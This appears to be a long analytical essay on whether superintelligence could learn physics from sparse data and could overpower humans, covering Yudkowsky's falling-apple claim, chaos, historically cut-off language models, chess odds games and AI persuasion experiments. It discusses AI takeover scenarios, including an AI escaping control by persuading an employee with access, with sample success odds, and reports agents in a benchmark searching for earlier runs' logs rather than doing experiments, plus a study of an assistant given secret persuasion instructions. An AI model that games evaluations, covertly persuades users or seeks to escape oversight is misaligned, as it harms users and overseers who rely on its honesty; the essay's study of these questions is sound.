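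Yudkowsky wants readers to imagine an AI in the humans' position and themselves in the aliens'. He argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". If the AI could see how a blade of grass bends, one frame might be enough.

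This story makes extreme assumptions about how fast the humans think and how much they know at the start. They fit half a billion years into three days, so they think about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens, whereas AutomatedCorp's researchers think only 50 times as fast as people. At 50 times human speed, a mind watching a webcam at 30 frames a second would have less than two seconds of thought for each frame. It could study a recording for longer, so speed matters more to the escape than to the apple. The humans also start with the mathematics and scientific experience of a mature civilisation.

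The bridging premise is that enough thinking can replace data. The story gives some reason to doubt this. Years of work by the best minds on Earth fail to decide between the two theories, and then the first 128 bits of the second grid provide strong evidence against one of them.

### Listing a theory and believing it

The claim about the apple could mean that the AI would include general relativity among its possible theories or, more strongly, that it would think the theory fairly likely to be true. Yudkowsky commits himself only to something close to the weaker reading, since he allows that the AI might consider Newton's theory more likely.

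The best-known criticism is a 2023 post against the strong reading by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. On that reading, Yudkowsky meant that three frames of an apple would make Newton's law of gravity one of the most likely theories, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would give general relativity a fairly high probability. titotal acknowledges that Yudkowsky might have meant less. But the important question is whether the AI could use what it had learned, since a monkey at a typewriter could also write down the right equations.

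The weak reading is plausible. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein needed it, and a superintelligence might explore much more mathematics than Riemann did without any empirical data.

Having the right theory on a long list of candidates could also save a lot of time later. Suppose an AI gives general relativity a probability of one in a trillion. Four independent observations, each a thousand times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, would raise that to about one in two, because 1,000⁴ is a trillion. A scientist who had never thought of the theory might not know which observations to make. So intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed, but their results still have to depend on whether the theory is true.

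### What three frames contain

An apple falling from rest drops about 0.5 centimetres between the first and second frames of an ordinary video, and about 1.6 centimetres between the second and third. The difference shows that it is accelerating. titotal accepts that a superintelligence could infer this much. If the apple turned slightly, a superintelligence might also infer from two frames that the world has three dimensions, because marks near the middle of the apple's image would move further than marks near its edge.

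Further frames soon add very little. Any three positions fit a constant acceleration, so the fourth frame is the first that can test whether the acceleration is constant. By the two-thousandth frame, there is hardly anything left to learn about how apples fall. The number of bits in a recording is a poor guide to how much a viewer can learn from it, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records many bits but nothing about the scene.

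Newton's law of gravity claims much more than that apples accelerate downwards. It states that all masses attract one another, so two falling apples should drift together. Newton's formula gives the force between two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart:

6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing by an apple's mass gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. In ten seconds, each apple would move

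½ × 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ × 10² ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ metres,

or a little over a nanometre. The post gives an acceleration about ten times too small, so it says that the apples would move only a tenth of a nanometre in that time. It also says that they would take five days to collide if nothing else acted on them, when the right answer is about 30 hours.

The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion. If the picture is a metre wide and 2,000 pixels across, one pixel covers nearly 400,000 times the distance that each apple moves. The post estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, about seven billion times as strong as the attraction between the apples. Averaging over many videos would reduce random errors, but if each video could locate an apple to within a tenth of a pixel, it would take about 1.5 billion videos to make the error as small as the effect. The apples might also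 alter the flow of air in a way that pulled them together, and no number of videos would separate that pull from gravity. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed a delicate balance, a ball weighing 160 kilograms and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

To an AI that didn't know about the Earth, two apples falling side by side would look like evidence against Newton's law, since they show no sign of attracting each other. To reconcile the law with what it saw, the AI would have to suppose that an unseen object had about 10²⁵ times the mass of anything in the picture. Simpler explanations would fit just as well, such as the ground pulling on everything equally or the camera being on an accelerating spaceship.

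Einstein's path to general relativity began with the idea that a person in a closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration. A superintelligence might well have the same idea when it saw an apple fall. But the idea implies that the AI couldn't tell from the frames whether the apple was falling under gravity or in an accelerating spaceship. The frames also couldn't show that Einstein was right and Newton wrong, because near the Earth's surface the two theories differ by roughly one part in a billion. Over the two centimetres that the apple falls, that is less than the width of an atom. Astronomers found evidence for the difference in the orbit of Mercury, which departs from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century.

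At the end of the post, titotal reveals that the pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with software that used neither theory of gravity. An AI would therefore have to consider that it was looking at a simulation whose programmers had included only the physics they needed. This trick proves slightly less than it seems to. The artist presumably made the grass bend because real grass bends, so even a fake picture carries some information about real physics, though it is very hard to extract.

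### Short laws and long pictures

Defenders of the claim about the apple argue that looking for Newton's force in the pixels is too human an approach. They ask instead what an ideal reasoner could infer, and they model that reasoner with Solomonoff induction, a mathematical scheme for learning from data. It treats every computer program that could have produced the data as a hypothesis. A program n bits long gets a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a program ten bits longer than another starts out about a thousand times less likely. The reasoner then discards programs whose predictions fail.

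Yudkowsky uses the scheme to explain the limits on what can be inferred from data. A single bit of data can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, so a hypothesis that starts with a weight of 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰ needs at least 8,000 bits of evidence to become likely. Suppose the laws of physics could fit into a program of 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. One of the story's grids contains more than 500 times as many bits, so by this count a few pictures would provide more than enough evidence.

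Most of those bits, however, have nothing to do with gravity. Many are redundant because neighbouring pixels and successive frames are so similar. Others record the shape of this apple or the position of that leaf. The program also has to produce the actual picture, not just the laws, so it needs bits to describe a camera, a light source, a planet and an apple.

The weights can then count against general relativity. A program that includes the whole theory could be longer than one that has the same camera and apple but simply makes things accelerate downwards. If it is 100 bits longer, it starts out 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times less likely. More frames of falling apples won't change this ratio if both programs predict them equally well.

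A defender can answer that the short program doesn't need to describe the apple separately, because in a complete universe a short set of laws might produce stars, planets, apples and webcams by itself. The program would then need only the laws and a kind of address for where to look, which might take fewer bits than describing an apple tree. This is a good reply, but nobody knows whether it is right. Testing it would require running whole universes and searching them for webcams, as Yudkowsky recognises when he asks readers to imagine infinite computing power.

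Solomonoff induction is therefore a guide to what the data could reveal in principle, which may be far more than people get from it. It gives little indication of how close a physical machine could come to that limit. Yudkowsky writes that he would bet against even a superintelligence coming remotely close to using its data efficiently, though not at very extreme odds. His strongest point is that a limit can exist and still be far above anything humans have reached, so arguing only that there must be some limit doesn't answer him.

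### Predicting a chaotic world

An AI that knew every law of physics would still need data to predict what happens next. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and so could see the future as plainly as the past. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, reply that many systems are chaotic, meaning that small uncertainties about them grow exponentially. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than a guess based on the historical climate.

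The growth is easiest to calculate for the simplified pinball table in Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023). A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres, separated by gaps L of at least 5 centimetres. Suppose our estimate of the ball's path is off to one side by a small distance d.

1. Because the disk is curved, the error changes the angle at which the ball strikes the surface by at least d/R.
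2. The ball bounces off at the angle at which it arrived, so the error in its direction is twice as large, at least 2d/R.
3. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disk, the error in its position has become at least 2dL/R.

With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. Once the error exceeds the radius of a disk, we can't predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

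| Error at the start | Bounces until the error exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 1 micrometre | 7 |
| 1 nanometre | 11 |
| 0.1 nanometres (about one atom) | 12 |

Measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces, since 5⁴ is 625. The last row is close to a physical limit, because under quantum mechanics no one, however intelligent, can determine both the ball's position and its speed much more precisely.

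A superintelligence might be much better at pinball than a person without making long predictions. Heninger points out that professional players don't rely on them either. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps where its path is easy to predict. If a player could measure the ball to within a micrometre after every bounce and nudge it back on course, the error would never exceed about five micrometres, and the ball could stay between the disks indefinitely.

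*chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much, because the same reasoning would apply to human beings. People can't predict the weather a month ahead, yet they have come to dominate the planet. This seems right as a reply to anyone who thinks chaos makes a powerful AI impossible, but it doesn't show that plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions would work.

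Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. AI Impacts, which published their work, acknowledges that unpredictable people might still be controllable. A con artist, for example, can respond effectively to what a victim says without having predicted it. Chaos therefore weakens takeover stories in which the AI predicts everyone's actions from the start, but it hardly affects those in which the AI keeps adjusting its plan.

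### Could an AI rediscover relativity?

Researchers can't show a superintelligence three frames of an apple, but they can run the prediction test on today's models by giving them only the knowledge of an earlier period and checking whether they make the next discovery. *Introducing talkie* (2026) quotes a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

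The Einstein Test, a 2026 proposal, would turn this question into a formal exam. A committee of experts would choose a historical breakthrough without telling the developers which one. It would then give the AI everything people knew before the breakthrough and ask it to solve the problems scientists faced at the time. The AI could request experiments, and a team of assistants would supply any results researchers of the period could have obtained. The AI would pass if it produced a theory equivalent to or better than the historical one.

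This test gives an AI far more to work with than the apple does. Einstein knew Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, his own special theory of relativity, and experiments showing to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate. An AI that passed would have shown that it could match Einstein's achievement given the same knowledge. Experts would also have to choose the data and describe the problem without revealing which facts turned out to matter, which is difficult when they know the answer.

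Developers have started to build models for such experiments. Michael Hla trained GPT-1900 on 22 billion tokens of text written before 1900. According to the model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he then trained it further to reason about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, such as radioactive decay, and work out why that physics can't explain them. But Hla chose the observations knowing that they had overturned the old theories, whereas physicists in 1900 had to work out which of many puzzles were important. Seeing that a theory fails is also easier than inventing its replacement.

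Talkie is a larger model, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. That is too late for Hassabis's question, because by then many people had written about general relativity. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a better candidate, TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens dating from 1700 to 1913.

Keeping later knowledge out of such models is hard. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie correctly names the US president in 1936, six years after its texts are supposed to end. Later knowledge can get in through the modern notes that libraries add to old books, or through the modern models that developers often use to teach a historical model how to answer questions. To avoid the second problem, Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM's practice answers almost entirely from words in its historical sources. When they tested it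 on descriptions of 2,344 historical events, it predicted those of events after 1913 less well than earlier ones, as a model without later knowledge should. But even one footnote about curved space could spoil a test of rediscovery.

A bigger obstacle is that the models aren't very capable. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Most questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%.

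| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 28% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 52% |

Some of the questions may use modern words or ideas that would be unfair to a model from 1913. Still, a system that does little better than chance on school science can't be expected to rediscover general relativity, and we learn almost nothing from its failure about what a superintelligence could do. Today's strongest models learn from vastly more text than survives from before 1911. Until developers can train a strong model on so little text, nobody running the test Hassabis describes will be able to tell whether a model failed because it lacked evidence about gravity or because it had too little practice at thinking.

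### The missing jump

In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind predicts that language models would fail this test no matter how much data they had. He divides discovery into three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds patterns in data, deduction derives consequences from assumptions, and abduction invents a new explanation for something puzzling. He thinks AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction, but that language models are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that science requires.

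Zahavy's evidence is the history of general relativity. Newton's theory fitted almost every measurement. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A system that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. Einstein started instead by imagining a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. Zahavy believes that this kind of insight depends on physical experience, and that an AI would need a realistic simulated world where it could act and observe the results. He accepts that a language model given Einstein's starting assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory.

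Part of this history supports Yudkowsky. If Einstein found a better theory when there was little evidence that one was needed, then thinking can sometimes go well beyond the obvious evidence. But Einstein was trying to reconcile theories that rested on many experiments, and a mind that had seen only an apple would have no such conflict to resolve.

Zahavy's conclusion about language models is stronger than his evidence, because how one physicist made a discovery doesn't rule out other ways of making it. A system might notice the conflict between Newton's instantaneous gravity and a finite speed of light just by comparing textbooks, and then try thousands of ways to resolve it. Zahavy agrees that an AI could find the conflict, but doubts that it would choose the right new assumptions.

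### Worlds with different laws

Another way to test whether models can discover laws is to invent new laws for them to find. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes how ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research, built five virtual worlds for chemistry, physics, ecology, genetics and cause-and-effect relationships. Each had about five rules unlike anything on Earth, so a model couldn't succeed by remembering a textbook. ARIA has kept the rules secret so that future models can't learn them in training.

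Albert, the system that explored these worlds, gives a language model several roles. It first takes measurements with three to six simulated instruments. It then proposes hypotheses, picks one to test, runs the experiment and repeats the cycle until it is satisfied or 24 hours have passed. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, so ARIA sealed off each run.

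The two leading models had different strengths. In chemistry, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in physics, ecology or genetics, and each of those worlds had rules that no model discovered. ARIA saw a large improvement over the previous six months, and both companies have released stronger models since June, so these scores are out of date.

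These results count somewhat against the view that language models can only repeat what they have read. However, outsiders can't tell how new the rules were, because a secret rule might be a familiar idea in a different form. The scoring was also generous. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best result, so a model with a 30% chance of a perfect run would get a perfect score about 66% of the time. ARIA also didn't penalize wrong rules, so a model could gain by submitting many guesses. This scoring rewards listing the right theory, as in the weak reading of the claim about the apple, more than knowing which theory to believe.

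Albert could also run as many experiments as it had time for, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about learning from very few. ARIA could test that claim by giving every model the same recorded measurements, then repeating the test with half as many, a quarter as many and so on. If each new generation of models needed only half the data of the one before, researchers could measure how fast thinking was replacing observation. If all the models began to fail at about the same point, the data would probably be the limit. The experimenters could also let some models choose their own measurements, to compare the value of well-chosen experiments with that of passive observation, such as watching through a webcam.

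### Mathematics

Mathematics can require no new data. A theorem follows from its axioms, so a mind that knows the axioms has, in principle, all the information it needs to prove it. AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics. Zahavy recounts that DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, that other systems reached gold the next year, and that one called Aristotle produced verified solutions to open research questions.

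In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. Computers had already checked more than ten trillion zeros and found every one on the line. That was strong evidence, but proving the hypothesis took reasoning, because however many zeros were checked, the next could still have been elsewhere.

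The ability to settle a mathematical question like the Riemann hypothesis would not enable a machine to work out physics from three video frames of an apple. A proof shows that the axioms allow only one answer to the question, whereas the frames are compatible with many different laws of nature. A better mathematician could describe those laws more quickly and completely, but she would need other observations to find out which of them was true.

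Other kinds of work fall between these two cases. Finding a flaw in a computer program is a little like proving a theorem, because an AI that has the code can often find the flaw by reasoning and confirm it by running the program. But whether a new drug harms the liver depends on facts about the body that may not be recorded anywhere. So evidence that AI is very good at mathematics should make us expect more from it in computer security than in medicine, at least until it can run its own experiments.

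Real AI systems also start with far more data than a webcam provides. In Yudkowsky's story, the humans spend millions of years working on frames before they read the aliens' physics papers, from which they learn far more than the aliens had. Language models are trained on our papers, so they don't need to rediscover gravity. The more useful question is how much people have missed in the experiments they have already done.

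## Does superior intelligence beat superior strength?

If a mind understood the world far better than people do, could it get its way when they opposed it? Two animal examples suggest opposite answers. Gorillas' survival depends on what humans decide, even though gorillas are much stronger. But Stephen Hawking, one of the most brilliant people of his time, couldn't have persuaded a cat to get into its carrier.

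### Gorillas, cats and emus

Bostrom told the first story in the preface to *Superintelligence*. Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, he wrote, "but we have cleverer brains", and so the fate of the gorillas now depends more on us than on them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem", according to Shortform's summary of his book *Human Compatible*. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives a brief version of the argument without the gorillas. With the gorillas and the bridging premise put back, it goes like this:

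1. Gorillas are stronger than humans, but humans have power over gorillas.
2. Humans have this power because they are more intelligent.
3. People will build machines that are more intelligent than humans.
4. Greater intelligence would do for the machines what it did for humans.
5. So people will have to find a way to keep power over machines that are more powerful than they are.

Russell uses "power" to mean the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. He doesn't think of intelligence as a single quantity, since a search engine has an excellent memory but can't plan, and a chess program is the opposite. Line 3 must therefore mean that machines will be better at whatever gave humans their power over other species.

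The web developer Maciej Cegłowski tells the cat story in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". His argument is roughly this:

1. Hawking is far more intelligent than his cat.
2. He can't persuade the cat to get into the carrier, and his disability prevents him from forcing it.
3. A new AI would also have no body, so it would have to get what it wants by talking to people.
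4. People would be as hard for the AI to persuade as the cat is for Hawking.
5. So the AI might not get what it wants, however intelligent it is.

Cegłowski adds that Einstein was physically able to grab a cat, but he would have had to use force, which has nothing to do with intelligence. His third example is from the 1930s, when Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to massacre emus but failed when the birds scattered.

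*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, published in 2017 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, answers the talk point by point. It argues that an internet connection is enough to act in a modern economy. An AI could trade shares, rent servers and hire freelancers, so it could pay somebody to put a cat in a carrier. People are also easier to persuade than cats, because they cooperate and act on abstract ideas. In reply to the emu example, MIRI argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People first fought rats with clubs and cats, then with traps, poison and birth control. Scientists have also developed mosquitoes that father only sons, which could drive a species to extinction.

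The point about hiring seems right, and it applies to Hawking too, since he could have asked someone to pick up the cat. The point about repeated encounters helps an AI less. After losing to the emus, the soldiers could go home and somebody could try again later, but people who caught an AI attacking them would learn from the attempt and might not give it a second chance.

Humans also have an advantage that gorillas lacked, because we design AI, whereas gorillas didn't design us. Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a summary of Bostrom's book, says "we get to make the first move."

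### Brains or culture?

Another objection to the gorilla argument is that line 2 gives individual brains too much credit. People with brains much like ours have existed for about 300,000 years but have farmed for only the last 12,000 or so. For most of those 300,000 years, they were little threat to gorillas. By the time they became a threat, their brains had hardly changed, but there were many more people, and they had learned much more from earlier generations.

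Cegłowski makes a similar point about technology. He says that if Intel's best chip designers were alone on a desert island, they would need centuries to make microchips again. He thinks people who worry about AI mistakenly treat intelligence as a property of single minds, when much of it belongs to a whole civilisation.

Bostrom already allows for part of this objection in his preface. He calls the human advantage in general intelligence "modest" and writes that it compounded as each generation built on the last. Gorillas have had just as many years to accumulate knowledge, so the difference in brains presumably mattered, even if humans needed culture to turn it into power. The objection is therefore best read as saying that a single clever machine would lack the very long time and large population that a slightly cleverer species needed to dominate the others.

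MIRI replies that an AI would be "an Einstein per blade" rather than a single Einstein. A blade is a thin server, and many fit in one rack. The Einsteins would start with humanity's accumulated knowledge and share every new insight immediately. They could also gain experience quickly. MIRI estimates that a doctor sees about 100,000 patients in a twenty-year career, and that Britain's National Health Service sees that many in 3.6 hours. A system that learned from a year of the service's records would gain the equivalent of about 50,000 years in practice.

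This is a good answer about knowledge, because language models learn from what earlier generations wrote. It is less convincing about numbers, since copies of one model often repeat one another's mistakes. It also leaves out equipment. The designers on the island already know how to make chips, but they have no factories, suppliers or electricity. An AI on a server would have the same problem unless people worked for it or gave it control of machines. Its access to the human economy might therefore matter more than whether it was as clever as one Einstein or ten.

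### What decides both stories

An unarmed person alone in a forest with an angry gorilla would probably lose the fight. If Hawking had a year instead of five minutes, and money for an assistant, he could decide where the cat lived, what it ate and whether it had kittens. These changes in circumstances reverse the outcome of both stories, even though everyone's intelligence stays the same.

The most important detail is the size of the cleverer side's material disadvantage relative to how much thinking helps with the task. Even a superintelligence couldn't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Thinking helps a great deal with inventing a vaccine, at least for someone with a laboratory. The gorilla story covers a contest that lasted thousands of years, which gave humans time to turn ideas into guns and roads, while the cat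 story covers a few minutes of talking to an animal that doesn't understand. Neither story shows which situation a conflict between people and AI would resemble.

Chess games can measure how much material a given advantage in skill is worth, because the stronger player can start with pieces missing. Players call this giving odds.

### Chess with missing pieces

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. He argued that discussing the details of the fight is pointless because the amateur can't expect to win. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal played the chess engine Stockfish to test whether extra material would change this.

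Chess ratings predict results. If one player is rated D points below another, the weaker player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400)).

Under the Elo rating formula, a chess player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about 9% of the available points. titotal estimated their own rating at 1,100 on the international chess federation's (FIDE) scale, compared with about 3,549 for the chess engine Stockfish. With that gap, the formula predicts about one point in 1.3 million games. But when Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. When it started without its two bishops, the results were about even. When it was missing only a rook, titotal lost about 20 games before managing a draw and needed some 30 more to get a win.

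Stockfish's results when it starts with missing pieces may understate how well a vastly superior mind can overcome a moderate disadvantage in resources. Stockfish normally chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply well, so it doesn't look for traps that only a weak player would fall into. Leela Chess Zero, another engine, has versions for playing with missing pieces. *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes a neural network that its developers specialised for this purpose. They trained such versions using models of how people play, according to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, so these engines are good at creating positions in which people go wrong.

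The results are very different from titotal's. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the engines on his home computers, described a tournament with prize money. The human players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed, which allows only a few minutes for a whole game. Starting without a rook, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. With the same handicap in online blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, it won 39, drew 11 and lost 9.

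Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, did no better in two of his three matches. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura lost at blitz 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. With an extra queen, he drew a match of bullet chess, which is even faster. The *'AI chess' directory* lists a match from a few years earlier, in 2020, in which the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 with an extra knight. The time limits and opponents differed, but the contrast suggests that engines have become much better at playing with a material handicap.

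In another online challenge, Leela gave up its queen in return for one knight, and Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters and nine International Masters (the title below grandmaster) failed. Jeffery Xiong eventually won the prize with a score of 20 to 14, after losing more games than he won on his first day.

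### The rating gap that each piece offsets

A handicap exactly offsets a rating difference when the two players score equally. If a player rated 2,400 breaks even against an engine rated 3,550 that starts without a rook, the missing rook offsets a gap of 1,150 points. Under the Elo formula, the human would score about one point in 750 games without the handicap.

| Leela starts without | Time for the human | Human rating that breaks even | Gap offset |
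|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 90 minutes | 2,600 | 950 |
| A rook | 90 minutes | 2,400 | 1,150 |
| Two knights | 90 minutes | 2,000 | 1,550 |
| A rook | 3 minutes | 2,900 | 650 |
| A queen, while the human lacks a knight | 3 minutes | 2,600 | 950 |
| A queen | 3 minutes | 2,400 | 1,150 |

The human also gets a few extra seconds for each move. The first three break-even ratings are Kaufman's estimates. The one for two knights is the least certain, because Leela did much worse than that estimate implies in the five games it played in Jerusalem. The next two come from Leela's results. For the last, Kaufman's *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* gives break-even ratings of 2,767 when Leela has White and 2,607 when it has Black. These are ratings from the website Lichess, which were about 280 points higher than FIDE ratings in the queen-for-knight challenge, so the average of the two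 is equivalent to a FIDE rating of about 2,400.

The gaps in the last column are rougher estimates. They assume that Leela at full strength would be as good as titotal's Stockfish, and nobody can check an engine's rating precisely against humans, because they almost never win or draw against it in normal games. But the order of the handicaps doesn't depend on the assumption about Leela.

Time matters as much as material. An International Master needs an extra rook to break even against Leela with 90 minutes, but an extra queen with three minutes. A player would need a rating of 2,900 to expect to break even in blitz with only an extra rook, and nobody has a rating that high. If an AI could force people to respond within minutes, their material advantage would be worth much less than if they could stop and think.

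Material is also worth more to people who know how to use it. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 points to an International Master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. In Jerusalem, every human who won with an extra rook played at least 97% accurately, as measured by Stockfish. The winners tried to simplify the position, as titotal did by exchanging pieces at every opportunity. Humanity's armies and power stations might similarly be worth less than they seem if people didn't know which ones mattered.

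The figures from casual online games probably overstate Leela's strength somewhat. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people stop playing once they win consistently, and that they hurry because Leela moves so fast. The Jerusalem tournament mostly avoided this problem, but it was small.

### Why chess may mislead

Chess has fixed rules, and both players can see the whole board, so an engine can examine thousands of legal continuations and calculate exactly what position each would produce. Outside chess, a plan may depend on facts that nobody can discover without an experiment, so the chess example overstates what thinking alone can achieve.

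In other respects, the chess analogy understates the advantage of superior intelligence. A chess engine can't hide that it is playing, invent a new piece or persuade an opposing piece to change sides. titotal mentions secret information, new technology and betrayal as advantages the more intelligent side would have in a real conflict. An AI might also avoid open conflict until it had acquired more resources, whereas Leela has to start every game without its rook.

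The size of the handicap an AI would face in a real conflict is also unknown, and no one has worked out its equivalent in chess pieces. Without its queen, Stockfish has 30 points of material to the human's 39 by the usual piece values, so the human has 30% more. An AI that people discovered early might face every army in the world while depending on humans for its electricity. titotal remarks that an AI would find it hard to outthink a missile on its way to its server farm.

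Chess refutes the claim that superior intelligence always wins, because even an engine that no human can beat on equal terms loses if it starts with too little material. It also refutes the claim that a large material advantage makes people safe, since many who would expect to win easily with an extra rook lose to Leela. We can't tell from these results whether humanity's advantage over a smarter AI would be large enough.

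### Talking people into things

An AI with few resources could get more by persuading people to help it. Cegłowski doubts that a vastly superior mind could think like a human any more than we can think like a cat. But today's models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and researchers have tested whether they can persuade people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included debating champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat.

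| Persuader | Average change in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from producing more text. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost immediately. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

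World-class debaters shifted opinion less than four points more than random members of the public did, so skill may make little difference in short political conversations. If so, even a much more intelligent persuader might gain little at human speed. This is only an extrapolation, because the experiments tested current models and a superintelligence might find methods that no debater knows.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the non-political chat, while talking to professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large (nearly three times in a June version of the paper). This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, but giving away part of a small bonus is very different from betraying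 an employer.

Most of the effect also wore off. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision about donating. This might not matter to an AI that needed one quick favour, but one that needed loyal supporters would have to keep talking to them.

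All these participants had agreed to have a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot argues covertly during ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use an assistant for everyday tasks. For some of them, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

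After eight weeks, this had moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about one percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader index of opinion, the covert effect was statistically detectable but about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

The effect was weak partly because four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument, even after Velez and colleagues added features to encourage conversations about the economy. But among people the covert argument did reach, the estimated effect on the index was still only 0.068 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Even so, users in the covert group rated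 the assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

A company that wanted to change millions of opinions without anyone noticing would therefore have to choose between being subtle and being effective. The experiment is less informative about an AI that could choose its targets and wait for the right moment. It also used restrained instructions and a subject few people have strong views on, and people may be harder to persuade on subjects they care about. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes US trials in which a six-minute conversation moved support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale.

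Neither study comes close to showing that an AI could talk people into anything. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of those who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI for about 14 minutes. That is remarkable for such a short conversation, but more than half still didn't support the position. However, an AI trying to escape human control might need to persuade only one employee who has the right password.

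Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1% of employees would agree to help and that the AI could approach 300 of them. If refusals cost it nothing, it would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one helper. Now suppose that another 10% would report the approach, and that the first report would end the attempt. The chance that somebody agrees before anybody reports it is then only

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 9%.

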